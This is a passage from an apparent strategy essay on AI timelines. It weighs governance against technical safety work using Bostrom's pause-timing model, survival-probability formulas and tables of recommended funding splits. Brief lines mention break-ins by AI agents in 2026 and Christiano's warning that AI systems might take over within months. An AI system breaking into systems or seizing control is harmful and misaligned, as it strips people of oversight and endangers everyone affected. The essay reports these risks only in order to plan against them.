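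Some AI companies have also moved towards MIRI's position. MIRI reported that in June 2026 Anthropic came out in favour of being able to slow or temporarily stop the most advanced AI work, so that society and alignment research could keep up. By the autumn, MIRI was citing calls for a possible slowdown from heads of AI companies and more than 1,000 employees.

It is hard to say how much of this MIRI caused. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 probably frightened more politicians than any book did. Sanders's bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and an option to pause is much weaker than a halt. If 30 people at MIRI spent three years on the new strategy, that would be 90 person-years of work. A field of 1,000 researchers does that much work in 33 days, so the strategy would need to delay AI by 33 days to make up for the time spent on it. A treaty would delay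 AI by far longer, while a bill that dies in committee might not delay it at all. MIRI's results so far are better evidence that opinion can change quickly than that AI will arrive later.

### Bostrom's case for a brief pause at the end

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues against a long delay. He considers only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

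His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If ageing no longer raised their risk of death, and they died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

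A more realistic choice is how long to wait while safety improves. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate with it (1/1,400). The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows the results for an initial risk of 50%.

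| Yearly fall in the risk | Best waiting time |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

In Bostrom's model, the optimal wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if safety hardly improves and a short wait is enough if it improves quickly. In other versions of the model, giving less weight to the distant future usually lengthens the wait, while assuming that life after superintelligence would be much better shortens it.

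The case for pausing late comes from a version of Bostrom's model in which the speed of safety progress changes. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Bostrom expects that once they have the real system, they will make very fast progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year, and then slow down as they run out of easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once AGI exists. In some, it is worth reaching AGI sooner so that the fast progress starts earlier.

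Bostrom agrees with Larsen and colleagues that time near the end is worth the most. Larsen and colleagues still consider earlier delay useful, but Bostrom often considers it harmful because people die while they wait.

When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best release date depends on the results. The developer releases the system soon if it keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. An if-then rule could put that into law, but someone would have to write the rule, build the tests and gain the power to enforce the rule well before AGI arrived. A six-month pause before release may therefore take years of governance work.

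Bostrom also considers who could carry out a pause. A leading company could pause, and its pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, perhaps with a military exemption, which would push AI towards destructive uses. A worldwide ban might avoid that problem but could become permanent. If the United States and China were about equally advanced, he suggests, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. That should be easier to verify than most limits on AI, because inspectors would not need to know what the chips were computing.

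Bostrom lists many other ways in which a pause could backfire. A pause that came too early could look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively when it ended. He says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

Critics mostly attacked Bostrom's decision to count only people who are alive today. In the replies to the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Kulveit objected that besides long and pleasant lives, these people also want their children to do well and the world not to end. Habryka argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a small chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not consider this view the whole of ethics but thinks it deserves some weight among others, and that governments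 in practice spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström added that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

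These are good reasons to reject Bostrom's willingness to accept very high risks. They weaken his case for pausing late much less, because that case depends on when safety research goes fastest. Anyone who also counts future generations should want a longer pause, because present deaths would then matter less relative to the risk of losing the whole future. But each month of the pause would still be most useful when researchers had the real system to study. The main weakness in his case is that a developer with a working AGI and competitors a few months behind might be unable to stop.

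### Whether policy has slowed AI so far

Requests and promises to pause AI development have a poor record. In March 2023, an open letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading company announced a pause. Anthropic's promise to pause under certain conditions lasted 29 months.

Some rules have delayed products. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, until OpenAI changed how it handled personal data. This kept Italians from using a model that already existed, and had no obvious effect on the development of the next one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require companies to publish and report information. The EU can restrict access to a model, which could reduce the reward for building it, but it has had that power for only four months.

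American chip controls have probably slowed some developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. DeepSeek still trained a leading model that year on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the controls. Because the controls apply to Chinese companies while American ones lead, they do little to delay the first transformative system. They may improve safety mainly by widening the American lead, which would give a company or government more room to pause late in development. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which could shrink that lead later.

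Limits on data centres would affect the leading companies directly. Bostrom expects that taxes on data centres, chip controls and laws that make it harder to lay off workers would slow AI somewhat, even if politicians adopted them for other reasons. The local restrictions American voters approved in November 2026 are too recent to have had much effect. Preventing a data centre from being built in 2027 would mostly reduce computing power from 2028 onwards, and the short distribution puts half of its probability before the end of 2028.

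Measurements of AI progress can rule out only a large slowdown. METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace is inconsistent with a large slowdown, at least at that company. But the estimate has a wide range, and it cannot show how fast Anthropic would have gone without any regulation or public pressure. The 79 advocacy staff in McAleese's count would need to delay AI by about seven weeks for each year they worked to match the same number of average researchers. That slowdown, about 13%, is too small to detect with such an estimate.

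## How the balance changes under different timelines

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the recommended split between research and influence is roughly even at every timeline, but the model omits maturation lags. A much simpler calculation, based on the three reference distributions, illustrates how lags affect the split. It is not a published result, and readers can easily redo it with their own numbers.

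### The basic calculation

A funder divides a fixed amount of effort between governance work (G) and technical work (T). Both have logarithmic returns, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value. They also have equal potential, meaning that a given amount of effort would achieve as much on either side if it paid off in time. Work that finishes after transformative AI arrives is worth nothing. The expected value is then

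Value = S(governance lag) × ln(G) + S(technical lag) × ln(T)

One more unit of governance work adds S(governance lag)/G, and one more unit of technical work adds S(technical lag)/T. At the best split these are equal, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving a unit from one side to the other. That gives

Governance share = S(governance lag) / (S(governance lag) + S(technical lag))

For a five-year law and a one-year safeguard, the middle distribution gives 0.500 / (0.500 + 0.946), or 35%.

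| Lags | Short | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical 1 year, governance 5 years | 14% | 35% | 44% |
| Technical 1 year, governance 10 years (a treaty) | 3% | 21% | 36% |
| Technical 5 years, governance 1 year | 86% | 65% | 56% |

Short timelines favour whichever kind of work is faster, technical or governance. The two opposing rules of thumb, that short timelines favour technical work and that they favour governance, are therefore each correct for the projects their supporters have in mind.

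A project's lag matters more than whether it is governance or technical work. Suppose a funder has four equally promising projects: a safeguard that takes one year, a theory programme that takes five, a company rule that takes one and a law that takes five. By the same reasoning, each project gets a share of the effort in proportion to its survival probability. Governance gets exactly half under all three distributions, but the two one-year projects together get 86% in the short case, 65% in the middle case and 56% in the broad case.

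Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, made a similar argument about much broader causes when it announced a new fund in 2026. It warned that a good project can suffer from the reputation of its category, and that fixed shares for each category go out of date as the best opportunities change. A funder that reserves 40% of its budget for governance has both problems, because the category includes an export rule that takes effect in days and a treaty that takes a decade.

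The formula gives shares of everyone's total effort, so the best split among new hires can be much more lopsided. McAleese counted about 500 non-technical and 600 technical staff in 2025. If all governance work took five years and all technical work took one, the middle distribution's target of 35% for governance would require the next 350 or so hires to be technical. If the lags were reversed, the next 640 or so should all work on governance. In practice, staff do a mixture of fast and slow work, so neither figure is a recommendation.

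Logarithmic returns also make the first bit of effort on any project look extremely valuable, so the formula never allocates zero to one. This is partly why a treaty gets 3% under short timelines. A small funder would do better to spend that 3% elsewhere, because it would be too little to pay for a serious campaign.

### Why the median is a bad planning date

Someone who thinks the short and broad distributions are equally likely has a median timeline of about four and a quarter years. If they planned as though AI would arrive exactly then, they would give no weight to a law that takes five years.

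The correct method is to average each project's chance of finishing in time across the two cases, then apply the formula. The law's chance is 13% in the short case and 79% in the broad case, which averages 46%. The safeguard's average is 90%, so governance should get a 34% share. Averaging the two recommended shares, 14% and 44%, would give only 29%, because it doesn't account for how much more the work is worth if there is time to finish it.

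The median also obscures the chance of late dates in Cook's analysis of what a better forecast is worth. An even mixture of two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039, has a median of 2030, which sounds like a short timeline, but a quarter of its probability falls after 2041.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the case of one-year technical work and five-year governance.

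| Assumption | Short | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 14% | 35% | 44% |
| Governance has twice the potential | 24% | 51% | 61% |
| Returns diminish more slowly | 1% | 17% | 36% |
| Technical work loses half its value every 2.8 years | 19% | 58% | 81% |
| Governance work loses half its value every 2.8 years | 9% | 16% | 14% |
| Governance also delays AI, starting after 1 year | 40% | 51% | 56% |
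| Governance also delays AI, starting after 5 years | 19% | 44% | 54% |

Doubling the potential of governance is enough to justify an even split under the middle timeline. Under the short timeline, a five-year law would need 6.4 times the potential of a one-year safeguard to justify the same split.

If returns diminish more slowly, with value growing as effort to the power of 0.6 (the top of the range that Cook and Corlouer gave for research), the funder should specialise much more. This is because doubling the effort on a project would cut the value of the next unit of effort by only about a quarter, compared with half under logarithmic returns.

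Cook and Corlouer guess that influence has a half-life of 2.8 years. Here that half-life applies from the moment the work is finished, and only the value remaining when AI arrives counts. Depreciation makes a large difference under the broad distribution but little under the short one, which leaves little time for decay. A safeguard finished in 2027 may be useless by 2038 if attackers have learned to get around it, while a law passed in 2031 could still be in force. Someone with long timelines should therefore put more into laws only if they expect the laws to last longer than the technical work.

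The rows on delay assume that the extra time is worth half as much as the governance work's direct effect. This makes the most difference in the short case, but only if the delay can begin quickly, because a law that takes five years to pass usually can't delay AI that arrives in two.

The difference between fast and slow delay helps explain how some forecasters with very short timelines reacted to the evidence of autumn 2026. After shortening their timelines in November, Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or a substantial slowdown rather than a rush of technical fixes. Ideally, they wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2017 paper on RLHF, warned that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. These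 views fit the calculation if companies or governments can agree to stop within months. But if a pause needs a treaty that takes as long as most arms-control treaties have, short timelines are a reason not to rely on it.

### When each kind of work is useless without the other

So far the calculation has treated governance and technical work as separate sources of value. At the opposite extreme, they are pure complements, such as a safeguard and the law that makes companies use it. If neither exists yet, nothing has any value until the slower of the two is finished. One simple formula for this is

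Value = S(longer lag) × √(G × T)

The survival probability now multiplies the value of the whole programme, so it doesn't change the best division of effort, which is 50% each under all three distributions. With a five-year law, the programme keeps 13% of its value in the short case and 79% in the broad case. In this case, short timelines are a reason to drop the programme or speed up its slower half, but not to move people from one half to the other.

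A verified treaty between the United States and China comes fairly close to this extreme, because the tools to verify it are unfinished and diplomats have not started on the text. Most other work is further from it, since developers already use RLHF and California already has SB 53. Cook and Corlouer estimated that by 2022 funders had spent about $198 million on research and $167 million on influence.

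Existing work matters because a new safeguard can be useful under an old law. Let g and t be the amounts of governance and technical work that already exist. With a one-year safeguard and a five-year law, the value of the new work depends on

(S(1) − S(5)) × √(g × (t + T)) + S(5) × √((g + G) × (t + T))

The first part covers cases where AI arrives after the new safeguard is ready but before the new law is. If g is zero, that part disappears and timelines don't affect the split. The table shows the best share of new effort to give governance when g and t are equal.

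| Existing work on each side | Short | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A tenth of the new effort | 11% | 40% | 47% |
| Half of the new effort | 0% | 23% | 41% |

If even a small amount of work already exists, the answers are close to those of the basic calculation. If more exists, no new effort goes to the law in the short-timeline case. The claim that governance and technical work need each other is therefore a weak reason to ignore timelines, unless the field is starting from nothing.

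### Which inputs matter most

The next table ranks the inputs by how far they move the governance share, mostly using the middle distribution and starting from 35%.

| Input | Range tried | Governance share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential of governance relative to technical work | A tenth to ten times | 5% to 84% | Guess |
| Lags | A ten-year treaty and a one-year safeguard, to a one-year rule and a five-year research project | 21% to 65% | Measured, but in few cases |
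| Depreciation | Governance fades quickly, to technical work fades quickly | 16% to 58% | Measured for American state policies, mostly guessed for AI |
| Timelines | Short to broad | 14% to 44% | Forecasters' judgement |
| Diminishing returns | Slow to logarithmic | 17% to 35% | Guess |
| Delay | None, to a valuable delay that starts after a year | 35% to 51% | Guess |

The order depends partly on the ranges. If potential differed by at most a factor of two in either direction, the share would run from 21% to 51%, and potential would matter about as much as timelines. But a tenfold range is reasonable because nobody has measured potential. People who agree on timelines can still disagree that much about how likely a law requiring outside tests would be to prevent a disaster.

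Whether lags or depreciation matter more also depends on the timeline distribution. In the short case, the same range of lags moves the governance share from 3% to 86%, while depreciation moves it only from 9% to 19%. In the broad case, depreciation moves the share from 14% to 81%, while lags move it from 36% to 56%. People with short timelines should therefore mainly ask how soon a project will produce results, and people with long timelines should ask how long those results will last.

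This ranking is a reason to spend less time arguing about arrival dates and more time estimating what a particular law or safeguard would achieve. Lags are also easier to study, because the time a state took to pass its last technology law is on record, while experienced forecasters still disagree by a decade about AI timelines.

### What a wrong forecast costs

The basic calculation also gives a price for planning with the wrong timelines. Let g now be the correct governance share and h the share that a funder chose. A funder with the correct split could achieve the same result with a smaller budget, and the fraction it could save is

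Loss = 1 − (h/g)^g × ((1 − h)/(1 − g))^(1 − g)

The table gives the loss for one-year technical work and five-year governance.

| Governance share chosen | If short is right | If middle is right | If broad is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14%, for the short distribution | None | 13% | 25% |
| 35%, for the middle distribution | 11% | None | 2% |
| 44%, for the broad distribution | 20% | 2% | None |

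Planning for the middle distribution is fairly safe, since it costs at most 11% of the budget. Getting the lags wrong can be much worse. For example, a funder that assumes governance is slow might give it 14%. If the short distribution is right, and governance work actually takes one year while technical work takes five, the loss is 74%.

A funder who confuses the short and broad distributions loses more by wrongly expecting AI soon (25%) than by wrongly expecting it late (20%). Cook found the same pattern with a very different method. Besides the spending model, he tried one in which a group either builds up its capacity, for example by training and hiring, or uses that capacity on urgent work. Correcting a mistaken certainty that AI would come soon raised the chance of success by 45%, compared with 18% for the opposite mistake. Cook's percentages can't be compared with those in the table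 because they mostly reflect when to act, not which kind of work to choose. Still, the agreement is some evidence that rushing in the confident belief that AI will come soon is the riskier mistake.

However, work aimed at early AI can still be useful if AI comes late. A reader of Ord's essay made this point and added that work aimed at late AI carries over less well if AI comes early. Forethought also expects research aimed at early AI to build a community that could turn to other problems if AI took longer. Neither the table nor Cook's figures fully account for these benefits.

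### The cost of switching

Forecasts change often enough that following each one would be expensive. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, according to the AI Futures Project's record of its past forecasts. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they made their large revision towards 2027. A funder who followed Lifland would have moved money into slow projects in late 2025 and out of them again in 2026.

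Suppose that moving money between governance and technical work wastes a third of it, because staff leave and half-finished projects close. If a funder unsure between the short and broad distributions raises its confidence in the short one from 40% to 60%, the best governance share falls from 36% to 31%. Adjusting the split would gain the equivalent of 0.7% of the budget but waste 1.9%, so the funder should keep its current split. If a funder instead switches completely from the middle distribution to the short one, adjusting the split gains 11% and wastes 7%, which is worthwhile if the new forecast lasts.

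Funders can avoid much of this waste by changing only their new grants. If grants last two years, about half of the money becomes available each year anyway, and nobody has to close a project early.

Progress already made is another reason to hesitate before switching projects. Suppose a team is two years into a five-year project and could abandon it for a one-year project, after a six-month changeover. Under the short distribution, switching makes sense only if the new project would be worth at least 48% as much as the old one. The threshold is 78% under the middle distribution and 92% under the broad one. Before the team started the five-year project, when it could have begun a one-year project at once, the threshold under the short distribution was only 16%.

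### Rules for funders

A funder should estimate the value of each project separately, multiplying its potential benefit by its chance of success and by the probability that it takes effect before transformative AI arrives. The funder can then add up the share going to governance. Setting that share in advance would mean rejecting a fast safeguard for a slow law, or the reverse, to fill a quota.

Someone without a firm view of timelines could start with the split for the middle distribution, with about two-thirds of their effort in work that produces results within a year or so and one-third in work that takes around five years. People who put most of their probability on the next two years should devote well over two-thirds to the faster work. Those who think 2040 is more likely than 2030 can go closer to half, if the slower work will last.

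The calculation applies to total funding, so funders also need to know what others are funding. The essay *We need unhobbled donors* predicts that a large amount of philanthropic money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and will change which projects lack funding. It urges individuals and small grantmakers to give quickly, before that money arrives, to projects that the largest funders will not start. Its author works in AI safety communications, policy and fieldbuilding, and so has a stake in this advice. The advice still makes sense for small donors who can decide in a week, because a large funder's slow approval process delays everything it supports.

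### Rules for organisations

An organisation with 20 lawyers cannot split its work 35% governance and 65% engineering, and it shouldn't try. Its main choice is between faster and slower projects that its staff can do well. A policy group that now expects advanced AI sooner can work on company rules, executive action or a bill already before a legislature, and leave new treaties to others.

Mowshowitz proposes a useful test. A good plan must not need more time than 2027 allows, and it must either still work or have a fallback if the crucial events come later. The first requirement is too strict to apply to every organisation, because the field as a whole should keep some five-year projects even under fairly short timelines. But it is a good way to improve a slow project. For example, a group that expects to spend five years on a law can aim to publish a model bill in the first year, which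 a legislature could use in an emergency.

Organisations also need a rule for when to change course. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would do little or no research into careers outside AI, and accepted that this would leave those areas more neglected. Over the rest of that year, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2028 to 2030. If 80,000 Hours had reversed its decision in response, it would have faced pressure to reverse it again within months. It would be safer to decide in advance what evidence would justify a change, such as a new median that lasts for two reviews in a row, six months apart.

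### Rules for individuals

One person does too small a share of the field's work to run into diminishing returns, so an individual should usually choose a single project rather than divide their time among several in proportion to their survival probabilities. The best one has the highest product of personal effectiveness, potential and survival probability.

Suppose a lawyer would be five times as effective working on a law that takes five years as on a technical project that takes one. Under the middle distribution, the law scores 2.5 and the technical project 0.95. Under the short distribution, the technical project scores slightly higher, at 0.81 to the law's 0.63. But a one-year governance project, on which the lawyer would be as effective as on the law, scores about 4.0 under the short distribution. Most people whose timelines shorten should look for faster work in their own field before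 they consider changing fields.

Retraining adds to the lag. In the short case, studying for two years before a one-year project lowers the project's chance of finishing in time from 81% to 31%, so the new career would have to be about 2.6 times as valuable per project to justify the switch. In the broad case, 1.1 times would be enough. By this comparison, short courses are better than degrees for anyone who expects AI soon, unless the degree is nearly finished.

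Many useful jobs need much less preparation. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, recorded in May 2026, Todd argued that people without a background in AI can move into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months. He cited surveys in which organisations named operations and communications among their biggest shortages. The interview summary gives the example of METR, which had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff to start one or two per quarter. Starting them all would take roughly four to eight years at that rate, so many would come too late under the short distribution. A good manager who helped METR hire faster could shorten the lag of many technical projects without doing any research.

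Todd, like Delaney, thinks the date to prepare for depends on a person's position. A new graduate who prepares for later dates should still keep a fallback in case AI comes early, for instance by choosing a first job that teaches lasting skills and produces something useful within a year.
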